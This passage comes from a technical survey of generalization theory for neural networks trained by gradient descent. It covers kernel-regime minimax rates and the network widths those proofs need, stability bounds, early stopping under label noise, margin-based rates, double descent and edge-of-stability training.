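For two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues fall like i^(−d/(d−1)), which gives γ = (d − 1)/d, or ½ for d = 2 and 0.95 for d = 20. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of result to networks with several hidden layers and to much more general input distributions. The eigenvalues there are of order i^(−(d+1)/d), so γ is again close to 1 when d is large.

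### The minimax rate

Under both assumptions, and apart from logarithms, the excess risk of kernel gradient descent over the regression function is at most of order

(ηT)^γ/n + (ηT)^(−2β)

provided the horizon stays somewhat below n. The first part is the effective dimension divided by the number of examples, much like the error d/n of linear regression with d weights. The second part comes from the components that training has not yet learned. The two are equal at a horizon of n^(1/(2β+γ)), which takes T of order n^(1/(2β+γ)) steps of constant size, and the rate there is

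n^(−2β/(2β+γ))

The horizon is below n only if 2β + γ > 1, so the theorems for networks assume this.

A rate is minimax for a class of problems if some method attains it across the whole class and no method can attain a faster one across the whole class. Nitanda and Suzuki state the second condition formally. For any rule that turns n examples into a function in the kernel's space, the class contains a distribution on which the rule's squared error exceeds a small constant times n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), with a probability that approaches 1 as the constant shrinks and n grows. Unlike the upper bound, this lower bound requires the eigenvalues to fall no faster than assumed.

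The stability rate of 1/n in the low-noise case is faster than the minimax rate n^(−1/2) for β = ½ and γ = 1. The two rates are consistent because the minimax rate concerns the hardest problems in a class that includes noisy labels, and a method can do better on easier problems.

To compare the two theories with noisy labels, suppose that wide networks can approximate the regression function, so that both benchmarks agree. With a penalty λ, the component along Φ_i adds ½c_i² · λ/(λ_i + λ) to the approximation error. For β up to ½, the source condition bounds the sum of these terms by ½B²λ^(2β). The regularity exponent is therefore α = 2β, and the stability rate n^(−α/(1+α)) equals the kernel rate with γ = 1. For β above ½, the approximation error cannot fall faster than λ, so α stays at 1 and the stability rate at 1/√n.

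| Smoothness β | Capacity γ | Best horizon, kernel | Kernel rate | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| 1/2 | 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | 1 | n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | 1/2 | n^(2/5) | n^(−4/5) | n^(−1/2) |

The kernel proof gives a smaller bound for two reasons. First, it bounds the part of the target that gradient descent leaves unlearned, instead of the larger penalised risk of a comparator. For β = 1, B = 1 and a horizon ηT of 100, the unlearned part adds at most 0.000007 to the risk, while the penalty alone is about 0.001 for a target with kernel norm ½. Second, it replaces ηT/n by (ηT)^γ/n, because noise can enter only through the components that training has reached. With eigenvalues 1/i², 10,000 examples and the same horizon, this reduces the noise term from 0.01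 to 0.0015, ignoring constants.

With many inputs, the second gain nearly disappears. For 20 inputs on the sphere and β = ½, the kernel rate is n^(−0.513). At 10,000 examples, that rate gives 0.0089, compared with 0.0100 for n^(−1/2), so a substantially faster rate needs a very smooth target.

### From the network to the kernel

The rate above is for kernel gradient descent. Extending it to a network requires showing that the trained network and the kernel method make nearly the same predictions. Two papers from June 2026 do this for deep networks and give explicit widths. Zhou and colleagues treat ReLU networks, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks Trained by (Stochastic) Gradient*, treat networks with smooth activations such as tanh. Both proofs follow the same steps. The table gives the squared distance between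 the predictors at each step, omitting logarithms and factors that depend on the depth L or the number of inputs d.

| Step | Smooth activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network to its linear approximation | (ηT)³/m | (ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3) |
| Linear approximation to kernel gradient descent with K_m | (ηT)⁴/m | (ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3) |
| Kernel gradient descent with K_m to the same method with K | (ηT)⁴/m | (ηT)⁴/m^(1/3) |
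| Kernel gradient descent with K to the regression function | (ηT)^γ/n + (ηT)^(−2β) | the same |

The linear approximation keeps the trained weights W but replaces the network with its tangent at the initial weights W_0, f_{W_0}(x) + ∇f_{W_0}(x) · (W − W_0). The error depends on the network's second derivative and how far the weights moved. In the two-layer tanh network from earlier, with inputs of length at most 1, the two outputs differ by at most 0.39‖W − W_0‖²/√m. For a distance of 10 and a million units, this bound is about 0.04.

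The linear approximation still differs slightly from kernel gradient descent, because training uses the gradients at the current weights, while the kernel K_m uses the gradients at the initial weights. Each step adds a small error, and the proof sums these errors over the run.

Replacing the random kernel K_m by its limit K is the most expensive step. If the two kernels differ by at most δ everywhere, each step separates the two predictors by up to about ηδ, which adds up to ηTδ on the training examples. These differences change the errors that drive all later steps. At a new input, the predictors can therefore drift apart by order (ηT)²δ. For smooth activations δ is of order √(d/m), so the squared distance is of order d(ηT)⁴/m. To make this as small as n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) at the best horizon, the width has to be at least of order

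m ≳ d · n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ))

which is d·n^(5/2) for β = ½ and γ = 1. For ReLU networks the kernels in the proof differ by order m^(−1/6) instead of m^(−1/2). The squared error then falls only like m^(−1/3), and the exponent of n triples to 15/2.

Proofs for two-layer networks avoid the extra step. A two-layer K_m is an average of independent random kernels, so one can show that it has the same effective dimension as K and compare it with the regression function directly. This argument fails for deep networks, so their proofs include the extra step.

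### How much width the kernel proofs need

Nitanda and Suzuki were the first to reach the minimax rate with a neural network. They trained a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting point, and averaged the weights over the run. Their proof covers only β between ½ and 1, and it requires the network's width to grow exponentially with the number of examples.

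Nguyen and Mücke replaced this with a polynomial in 2023, for plain gradient descent with early stopping and any β with 2β + γ > 1. For β ≥ ½, they need a width of order d⁵ · n^(2β/(2β+γ)), up to logarithmic factors. At β = ½ and γ = 1, the method needs on the order of d⁵√n hidden units and √n steps. A comparable result by Braun and co-authors, for targets whose Fourier transform satisfies a smoothness condition, also needs about √n units but n^(7/4) steps. Nguyen and Mücke's saving comes from a sharper bound on how far the weights move. They show that, when the target lies in the kernel's function space, the weights stay within 160 · log T of their starting point, instead of order √(ηT). The error of the linear approximation then hardly grows with T.

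Li and colleagues proved in 2023 that early-stopped ReLU networks with more hidden layers reach the minimax rate, and *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023) proved the same for residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Both results require only that the width be "sufficiently large". The 2026 papers describe their rates as the first for their kinds of deep network, but for fully connected ReLU networks, the new part is an explicit width that grows polynomially with n, d and L. Li and colleagues also found a possible gap in two earlier proofs. Those proofs show that a wide network is close to the kernel method at each input, but the width needed might differ between inputs. Bounding the population risk requires one width that works for all inputs at once, as in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023), which proves the minimax rate for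 two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs.

The table compares the widths at β = ½ and γ = 1, where both theories give 1/√n. The last column uses 10,000 examples and 20 inputs and sets constants, logarithms and depth factors to 1.

| Type of proof | Network | Width | Hidden units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, 2022 | two layers, smooth | n^(3/2) | 10⁶ |
| Kernel, 2023 | two layers, smooth | d⁵ · n^(1/2) | 3 · 10⁸ |
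| Kernel, 2026 | any depth, smooth | d · n^(5/2) | 2 · 10¹¹ |
| Kernel, 2026 | any depth, ReLU | n^(15/2) | 10³⁰ |

In 2023, Wang and colleagues justified the stability approach partly by arguing that most kernel analyses require very wide networks or cover only special classes of functions. The objection about width no longer holds in general, because for two-layer smooth networks the kernel proof now requires fewer hidden units than the stability proof once n exceeds d⁵. That threshold is 3,125 examples for five inputs and 3.2 million for 20.

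The constants favour the stability proof, though. At T = 100, the bound of 160 · log T on the distance travelled is about 740, whereas the older bound √(2C_0ηT) is at most 10. Nguyen and Mücke bound the error of the linear approximation by a constant times the cube of this distance, divided by √m. Reducing that bound to 0.1, the order of the other errors at this horizon, takes about 10¹⁹ hidden units even if the constant is 1. The stability proof of Lei and colleagues, with explicit constants, requires about eight million units at the same horizon when the comparator is close to the starting point.

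The objection about width still holds for ReLU and deep networks. Even for two-layer ReLU networks with 20 inputs, *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) requires a width of about n^6.4 · d^(5/2). The objection about special functions applies to all these results, since they depend on how smooth the regression function is relative to one particular kernel.

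Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate in deep networks, but with a larger width. For smooth activations at β = ½ and γ = 1, the width is d·n³ instead of d·n^(5/2). The number of steps is n^((2β+1)/(2β+γ)), so one pass over the data suffices when γ = 1. For β = γ = ½, the theorem requires n^(4/3) steps, or about 22 passes over 10,000 examples.

### What depth adds

The kernel results show that deep networks can match kernel methods, but not that depth helps. Both 2026 papers initialize the last hidden layer with the twin units described earlier, which make the initial output zero and cancel the initial gradients with respect to all earlier layers. The limiting kernel therefore contains only the gradients of the last hidden layer, and the deep network behaves like one trained layer on top of fixed random layers.

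Training all layers of a ReLU network in the kernel regime would not improve the rate either. Nguyen and Mücke cite a 2020 proof by Bietti and Bach that the tangent kernels of deep and two-layer ReLU networks have the same eigenvalue decay. Both 2026 theorems depend unfavourably on the depth L. For smooth activations, the width and the risk bound contain a factor C^L for some constant C ≥ 1. If C were 2, ten layers would multiply the bound by about 1,000. For ReLU, the risk bound has no such factor, and the width grows like a power of L, at least L^14.

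In experiments, networks stay close to the kernel method at much smaller widths than the theorems require. In their smooth-network paper, Zhou and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in five dimensions and used the target 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04. They trained networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units per layer and compared them with infinite-width kernel gradient descent over five runs. Wider networks stayed closer to the kernel method, and their test errors approached that of the kernel method. After a short initial phase, the gap between the network and the kernel method shrank during training, whereas the bound on it grows like (ηT)⁴.

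Even with only 100 examples, the theorem would require at least 500,000 units for this problem, so its width condition seems very pessimistic. But the target is a quadratic polynomial, a sum of a few of the kernel's smoothest eigenfunctions, which is about as easy as a target can be. The experiment also does not vary the number of examples, so it tests the approximation but not the rate.

### Rates for ordinary smoothness

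Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, criticises kernel smoothness for being hard to interpret, and assumes instead that the regression function is p times differentiable in the classical sense, where p can be fractional. Stone showed in 1982 that the minimax rate for such functions of d inputs is n^(−2p/(2p+d)). Kohler proves this rate, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, for any p of at least ½. The estimator is a weighted sum of many small deep networks with logistic activation, and gradient descent trains all their weights.

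The two kinds of smoothness give matching exponents. If γ = d/(d + 1), as Li and colleagues found, and β = p/(d + 1), the kernel rate is exactly n^(−2p/(2p+d)), and the condition 2β + γ > 1 becomes p > ½. For example, a function of 20 inputs with only one derivative has β = 1/21 and a rate of n^(−1/11), so halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

Kohler's proof works because the weights stay bounded, which limits the complexity of the functions that training can reach, and because a wide network with random initial weights is likely to have a good network nearby. Kohler also shows that the rate is the same if gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the small networks at their initial values. As with the kernel results, the proof does not require the hidden layers to learn anything. The number of weights is very large because it is a power of n, and Zhou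 and colleagues report that the exponent is proportional to L(2p + d)⁴. For p = 1 and 20 inputs, (2p + d)⁴ is 234,256.

Depth does improve the rate for a different estimator, the deep network with the lowest possible training loss. Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that this estimator converges faster for functions built in stages, where each stage combines only a few intermediate results. If every stage combines two numbers and has one derivative, the rate is n^(−1/2) up to logarithms, however many inputs there are. In practice nobody knows how to find this network, and neither Kohler's theorem nor the kernel results extend the faster rate to gradient descent.

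### Stability for three layers

The stability approach has also been extended beyond two layers, but only to three. Wang and colleagues add a second hidden layer of m units, divide by m^c at each hidden layer, and train both weight matrices while keeping the output signs fixed.

The two-layer proof uses a single smoothness constant ρ that holds for all weights. The proof fails for three-layer networks because the gradient with respect to the first weight matrix contains the second, so the curvature can grow with the size of the weights. This makes the argument circular. The proof that the weights stay close to their initial values needs every step to lower the loss, which requires a step size below about 1/ρ, but ρ now depends on how far the weights have moved.

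Wang and colleagues avoid the circularity by induction over the steps. For c above ½, they first show that the weights move by at most ηt · m^(2c−1). This bound is very loose, reaching a million when c = ¾, the network has 10⁸ units and the horizon ηt is 100. But the curvature contains negative powers of m, which keep it below a fixed constant ρ̂ along the whole path if the network is wide enough. With a step size of at most 1/(8ρ̂), every step then lowers the loss, and the usual bound √(2C_0ηt) follows, which is 10 in the example if C_0 = ½. The gradients are then nearly co-coercive, and the stability argument works as before.

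At c = ½, the kernel scaling, the first bound contains a factor of 2^t, which exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues leave this case open, and the kernel proofs for deep networks cover only this case, so the two sets of results do not overlap.

For c above ½ and a horizon of at most order n, the excess risk over W* is at most of order

(ηT/n) · L(W*) + A

where A is the approximation error, as in the two-layer case. The width must be of order (ηT)⁴ for c of at least 9/16, and for smaller c it must be of order (ηT)^(1/(4c−2)), which grows without limit as c approaches ½.

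The norm bound ‖W*‖ ≤ m^(½−μ) turns this into a rate. For c of at least 9/16, A is of order m^(1−2μ)/(ηT) = (ηT)^(3−8μ), which is at most 1/√n if the horizon ηT is at least n^(1/(2(8μ−3))). The generalization term limits the horizon to at most √n, so both conditions can hold only if μ is at least ½. At μ = ½, the horizon is √n and the width is n², or 10⁸ units for 10,000 examples. In the low-noise case, the rate improves to 1/n with a horizon of n and a width of n⁴. The two-layer theorem holds for smaller μ at larger c because its generalization term shrinks with width, while the three-layer proof uses the constant ρ̂.

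The condition on μ is very restrictive. If the best network's norm is at most 1, its output differs from a constant by at most BB′ · m^(1−2c), where B and B′ bound the activation and its slope. With tanh activations and 10⁸ units per layer, its output is within 0.1 of zero at c = 9/16 and within 0.0001 at c = ¾. As in the two-layer case with c + μ above 1, the norm bound can hold at all widths only if no network predicts better than a constant.

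The excess risk bound does not use the norm bound, so an assumption about the distance from initialization could replace the norm bound. But the width conditions also contain the norm of the initial weights. If these weights are standard normal, the second weight matrix alone has norm about m, and the conditions fail for every c up to 1. The theorem therefore needs an initialization much closer to zero than the random ones in the kernel results.

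## What happens when training does not stop early?

With noisy labels, the bounds on the excess risk are smallest at a horizon well below n, but practitioners often train until the network fits every training label. Training this long can increase the excess risk a lot when the labels are noisy, but increases it only slightly when the network can separate two classes by a clear margin and trains on the logistic loss. In some experiments, the test error rises and then falls again as training continues.

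### Fitting noisy labels in regression

A network that matches every training label also fits the noise in those labels, and the harm depends on how much this changes its predictions at other inputs. In the earlier example, labels are 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. A predictor that copies the label of the nearest training input is off by 0.4 on half of all new labels, so its risk is ½ · ½ · 0.4² = 0.04. That is twice the noise floor of 0.02, and more data do not reduce it. Averaging the ten nearest labels gives a risk of 0.022.

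A predictor could also match every label with spikes so narrow that new inputs almost never fall inside them, which would keep its risk near the minimum possible. Wu and colleagues describe the counterpart in linear regression, known as benign overfitting. For some input distributions, the excess risk of the shortest weight vector that fits all the noisy labels goes to zero.

Overfitting is not this harmless for neural networks on every problem. According to *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2021), Köhler and Krzyżak proved in 2019 that networks whose training loss falls faster than 1/n are inconsistent in general. For every large enough n, there is a distribution with label variance ¼ for which the expected risk exceeds the noise floor by a fixed constant. The inputs in these distributions take only isolated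 values.

An example shows how isolated inputs can cause this. Suppose the input takes n equally likely values, where n is the sample size. A new input then has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once in the sample. At such an input, the fitted network returns a single noisy label, and its excess risk is half the label variance, or 0.125. The overall excess risk is therefore at least 0.37 · 0.125 ≈ 0.046 at every sample size. The distribution changes with n, as the theorem allows. With a fixed, finite set of input values, each value would eventually appear many times, and the best fit would average out the noise.

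Kuzborskij and Szepesvári also give two positive results for two-layer networks with smooth activations, inputs on the unit sphere and a regression function of bounded slope. They compare each new input with the nearest training input and bound the excess risk by three quantities:

- the change in the regression function between the two inputs;
- the change in the network's output between them;
- the network's distance from the regression function at the training input.

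Both changes add a term of order n^(−2/(2+d)) to the squared error, because the squared distance to the nearest training input shrinks at that rate. If the labels have no noise, the distance at the training inputs goes to zero as the network fits them, so the bound holds even for unlimited training. If the labels are noisy, training has to stop before the network fits them. The theorem for noisy labels assumes the source condition with smoothness β above ½ and applies after about n^(1/(2(β+1))) steps of size 1. With β = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is 10 steps, while the noise-free theorem allows any number above roughly n ln n ≈ 92,000.

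One step in the proof bounds the trained network's slope by a constant that depends on neither n nor the number of steps, which looks too strong. If two training inputs lie 0.01 apart and have labels 0 and 1, a network that fits both must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them, and the paper's own convergence theorem shows that a wide enough network does fit both. Both of the paper's conclusions have independent support in other settings, from the stability and kernel proofs for early stopping with noise and from the √(Q/n) bound of Arora et al. for long training without noise.

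### Noisy classes and the logistic loss

In classification with labels y = ±1, training usually minimises the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which falls towards zero as the score y·f(x) grows but never reaches it. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, train a two-layer ReLU network on this loss and assume only that the inputs are bounded. As the sample grows, the population risk and the share of misclassified examples each approach the lowest value that any predictor can reach, and the network's outputs, passed through a sigmoid, approach the true class probabilities.

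The theorem requires an enormous width. It uses n^(1−ξ)/8 steps and a width of n^((40/3)(1−ξ)), for any ξ between 0 and 1. With ξ = ½ and n = 10,000 examples, that is about a dozen large steps and 5·10^26 hidden units.

Ji and colleagues prove a result about noisy data with a single input variable. If a rule gives every training example its own label and predicts the shared label everywhere between two neighbours that agree, its error rate stays above the optimum by a constant. For example, suppose the true class is the same everywhere and 10 per cent of labels are wrong. Both neighbours then have the wrong label in 1 per cent of the gaps, where the rule errs 90 per cent of the time instead of 10. This adds 0.008 to its error rate. The result is weaker than a proof that a network has to stop early, and the argument does not carry over to higher dimensions, where a point has many more neighbours.

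Wu and colleagues prove a sharper separation for linear logistic regression. The inputs are Gaussian and vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples. The labels are random given the input, but with this many directions some weight vector still classifies every training example correctly, so the training loss has no minimiser. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one that puts the decision boundary farthest from the nearest training point.

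The population risk goes to infinity, because the loss on each misclassified example grows with the weights. If the final direction misclassifies 10 per cent of new examples, with an average score of −0.5 per unit of weight length, then at length 100 these examples alone add at least 0.1 · 50 = 5 to the risk. By comparison, a model that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.69.

Early stopping prevents this growth. Let θ* be the true weights. While the training loss is still above that of θ*, the basic inequality for convex losses, with θ* as the comparison point and a start at zero, gives ‖θ_t − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖, so ‖θ_t‖ ≤ 2‖θ*‖. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss reaches that of θ*, or that of a truncated version if θ* has infinite norm. The excess logistic risk then goes to zero for every problem of this type. If the variances of the inputs fall like i^(−a) and θ* has small enough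 norm, the rate is n^(−a/(1+a)) up to logarithmic factors, which is n^(−2/3) for a = 2.

The infinite risk could come only from the length of the weight vector, which does not affect which class the model predicts. Wu and colleagues therefore also bound the error rate. If the signal lies in a few directions and the total number of directions is of order n ln n, where n is the sample size, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising the sample size to its fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10^16.

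Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, extend the comparison to two Gaussian clusters with randomly flipped labels. They stop gradient descent at the first step where the norm of the weights reaches four times that of the best weights. The excess error rate is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)) when the i-th variance within a cluster falls like i^(−2a), and of order (log n)/n when the variances fall exponentially. A matching lower bound shows that no classifier can achieve a faster rate across all cluster positions.

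For classifiers that fit every training label, their lower bound is of order n/d when the number of inputs d is much larger than n, even if the signal does not lie in a few directions. When d is of order n log n, the bound shrinks only like 1/log n. With 10,000 examples, that is about 0.11, ignoring constants, compared with 0.002 for early stopping with a = 1. When d is of order n², the bound is only of order 1/n, so it does not rule out harmless overfitting in very high dimensions.

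Buna and colleagues trained on 972 examples with 3,888 inputs each and 10 per cent of the labels flipped. For both kinds of variance decay, the excess error rate first fell and then rose as training approached a perfect fit. These results show that stopping early helps linear classifiers, but they don't cover neural networks. Both stopping rules also depend on the best weights, which are unknown, so they show that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

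### Classes with a margin

Long training is much safer when the classes do not overlap. The relevant assumption concerns the network's gradients at the starting weights. Let v be a change in the weights of total length 1. The training data have margin γ if some v satisfies

y_i ∇f_{W_0}(x_i) · v ≥ γ for every example i.

Moving the weights a distance s along v then raises every score by about sγ, if the network is wide enough for the linear approximation to hold. A distance of (ln T)/γ is enough to bring each score to ln T and the logistic loss to at most 1/T. For γ = 0.1, this distance is 69 for T = 1,000 steps and only 138 for a million steps. So even for very long runs, there is a good comparison network close to the initial weights.

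Squared loss is zero only when the output equals the label, and it penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. Logistic loss is small whenever the output is large and has the right sign. The gradients also shrink at different rates. At a loss of ℓ, the slope of the loss in the output is at most ℓ for logistic loss and exactly √(2ℓ) for squared loss. At a loss of 0.0001, for example, the slopes are at most 0.0001 and about 0.014, respectively. At the same small loss, an example therefore influences the weights far less under logistic loss.

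These properties lead to rates near 1/n. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Taheri and Thrampoulidis reached a rate of 1/(nγ²), up to logarithms, for two-layer networks with smooth activations. The 2025 paper proves a rate of L⁶/(nγ²), again up to logarithms, for ReLU networks with L layers. An earlier bound for deep networks with smooth activations grew exponentially with depth. The new rate's dependence on n and γ is nearly the best possible, but the constants are large. With three layers, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, L⁶/(nγ²) is 7.3. The theorem also requires a width of at least n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, which for 20 inputs is about 10^29 units per layer.

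An experiment tested the prediction on an artificial problem whose label depends on two of d inputs, so that 1/γ is of order d and the bound is of order d²/n. Two-layer ReLU networks with 128 units, trained for 500 steps of size 0.1, had a test error of about 0.15·d²/n, which agrees with the theory in a case where the margin is known. The theorem covers only horizons of order n and bounds the average risk over the run, so it does not show what happens if training continues.

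*Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers longer runs. Its bound applies to two-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which place an adjustable function of one variable on each connection instead of a fixed activation at each unit. When the number of steps T is at least of order n, the expected risk after the last step is at most of order 1/(γ⁴n), up to logarithmic factors. The required width grows only like a power of ln T.

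The proof bounds the generalization error by the product of η/n, the squared distance to the comparison network, and the sum of the training losses. The squared distance and η times the sum are each of order (ln T)²/γ², so the bound is of order (ln T)⁴/(γ⁴n). Going from 10,000 to 100 million steps doubles ln T and raises this bound 16-fold, while a stability bound proportional to ηT/n would rise 10,000-fold. If T is at most a power of n, ln T and ln n are of the same order, and the extra training changes only the constants in the bound.

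In experiments on artificial data and on MNIST digits, test accuracy levelled off after about 256 steps, even where further steps still improved training accuracy. When the experimenters added noise to every gradient to protect the privacy of the training examples, test accuracy peaked at around 64 steps and then fell, because each further step added noise.

Wang and colleagues also measured margins on three artificial data sets. At a width of 512, the margins were 0.05 to 0.10 for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and 0.01 to 0.03 for ReLU networks with the same number of weights. With 10,000 examples, these margins make 1/(γ⁴n) about 0.9 to 12 for the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The theorem explains why long training does little harm, but it does not predict the error rate.

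Separating the training data is not enough, as the noisy logistic regression problems show. The margin must also stay away from zero as the sample grows, and label noise prevents this. The smallest of n numbers is at most their average, so

γ ≤ (1/n) ‖Σ_i y_i ∇f_{W_0}(x_i)‖.

If the labels are coin flips and no gradient is longer than 1, the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by its ±1 label, typically has length at most about √n. The margin γ is then at most about 1/√n, so 1/(nγ²) is at least about 1 at every sample size. If only 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the same argument applies to the mislabelled examples together with an equal number of randomly chosen correct ones. The margin is then at most about 1/√(0.2n), so 1/(nγ²) stays above roughly 0.2.

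### When the test error falls twice

In some experiments, the test error falls, rises and falls again within a single training run. This is called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass over the data. Experimenters usually produce it by adding label noise, following Nakkiran and co-authors. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the double descent disappeared when the noise was removed.

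That paper attributes the effect to two stages. While test accuracy fell, the features in the network's hidden layers got worse. During the recovery, the noisy labels dominated the updates to the output layer. A linear classifier fitted to the hidden features was more accurate on clean labels than the network itself, so the output layer was using the features poorly.

Label noise may not be the only cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained networks to sort simulated collider events into four classes. The test loss fell a second time on 7 million events with the classes in their natural, unequal proportions, but not on 800,000 events with classes of equal size. The proposed explanation is that imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features. The two data sets also differ almost ninefold in size, so the comparison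 does not isolate the effect of balance.

Linear regression can produce the same pattern when it learns features at different speeds. Suppose a model has six independent directions and is trained from zero with small steps, and that fitting any direction completely adds 0.1 of noise to the excess risk. Five directions have curvature 1, and each adds 0.2 to the excess risk if its signal is left unfitted. The sixth has curvature 0.001 and adds 1 if left unfitted. As before, training fits a fraction 1 − e^(−s·ηT) of a direction with curvature s.

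| Horizon ηT | Excess risk, five fast directions | Excess risk, slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| 2,400 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The total rises between horizons of 1.1 and 6 because the fast directions start to fit noise before the slow direction has learned anything. It then falls because the signal in the slow direction is large.

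This does not contradict the bounds, which are only upper limits on the risk. For this problem, the linear regression bound from the section on stopping is 0.5·ηT + 1,001/(ηT), after adjusting for the length of the inputs. It is never below about 45, so all the values in the table are consistent with it. But stopping at the horizon that minimises the bound, also about 45, gives a risk of 1.41, while a much longer run reaches 0.59. Stopping as soon as the loss on a held-out set starts to rise can also end training too early.

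In the more familiar form of double descent, test error falls a second time as the network grows beyond a certain size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that one should no longer expect this under early stopping and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers.

Most stability bounds on non-convex training are vacuous for runs much longer than n steps, as El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*. They therefore study an idealised end point of training, the deep ReLU network with the smallest weights that fits every label. They prove that its output changes little when one example changes if its early layers are stable in this sense and the next weight matrix is close to rank one, so that it passes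 on essentially a single number. They also construct a case without such a matrix in which the early layers are stable but the output is not.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Suppose some network fits the data with weight matrices of norm at most B. When B = 2 in a five-layer network and the second matrix has rank exactly one, the factor multiplying the instability of the early layers is about 500, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires B to stay bounded as the sample grows, which fails when fitting the label noise requires ever larger weights.

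## Do the assumptions hold for networks trained in practice?

Most of the proofs above assume a smooth, bounded activation, a fixed output layer, and plain gradient descent with a small constant step size. They also rely on two properties of very wide networks. The weights stay so close to their initial values that the gradients hardly change, and the training loss has only slight negative curvature. Practical networks violate most of these assumptions, but some violations matter much more than others.

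### The activation and the output layer

Modern networks mostly use unbounded activations such as ReLU or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU fits the stability proofs fairly well because its slope never exceeds about 1.13 and its second derivative never exceeds about 0.80, and these two limits control the negative curvature. The proofs also assume that the activation itself is bounded, but they use this mainly for the crude bound on the residual in the formula for ρ.

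The output of a two-layer ReLU network is linear in the hidden weights between kinks, so the loss is convex there. At a kink, the slope of the loss can drop suddenly, which amounts to infinitely negative curvature. No finite ε covers these kinks, so ReLU networks need separate proofs.

Freezing the output layer looks more like a convenience. For losses with bounded slope, Richards and Rabbat's generalization bound also applies when both layers train, as long as the output weights stay bounded during training. Their bound on the full excess risk, however, requires either a frozen output layer or the modified penalty mentioned earlier.

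### Step sizes at the edge of stability

The step-size assumption fails more clearly. Practitioners almost never use full-batch gradient descent (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*), and even full-batch runs typically use larger steps than the theory allows.

Along a direction with curvature a, one step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. For a = 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weights overshoot but still converge. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, so the oscillations grow, as they do whenever a exceeds the threshold 2/η. The stability theorems require η ≤ 1/(2ρ), where ρ is an upper bound on the curvature, so under their assumptions the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, is at most 1/(2η), a quarter of that threshold.

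Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose throughout training after a brief initial dip. With η = 0.01, it rose to 2/η = 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. After about 215 more steps the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss still fell over longer periods, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability.

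Training can be very slow if it stays below the edge. In one comparison with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps at a step size small enough to stay below the edge and 1,000 at a larger one. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a convolutional image network, with steps small enough to follow the gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A step size of 0.3 is stable at the start of that path, but the step size must be below 0.0009 to be stable throughout.

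Theorists have since explained why training survives at the edge. Damian and co-authors showed in 2023 that large oscillations along the sharpest direction change the gradient in a way that pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend this argument to stochastic gradient descent. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction. Training raises the sharpness at a rate α, and the oscillations lower it at a rate (β/2)x², so x² settles at about 2α/β on average. Gradient noise with variance σ² along this direction adds η²σ² to x² at every step. To keep x² steady, the sharpness must settle below the threshold:

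sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

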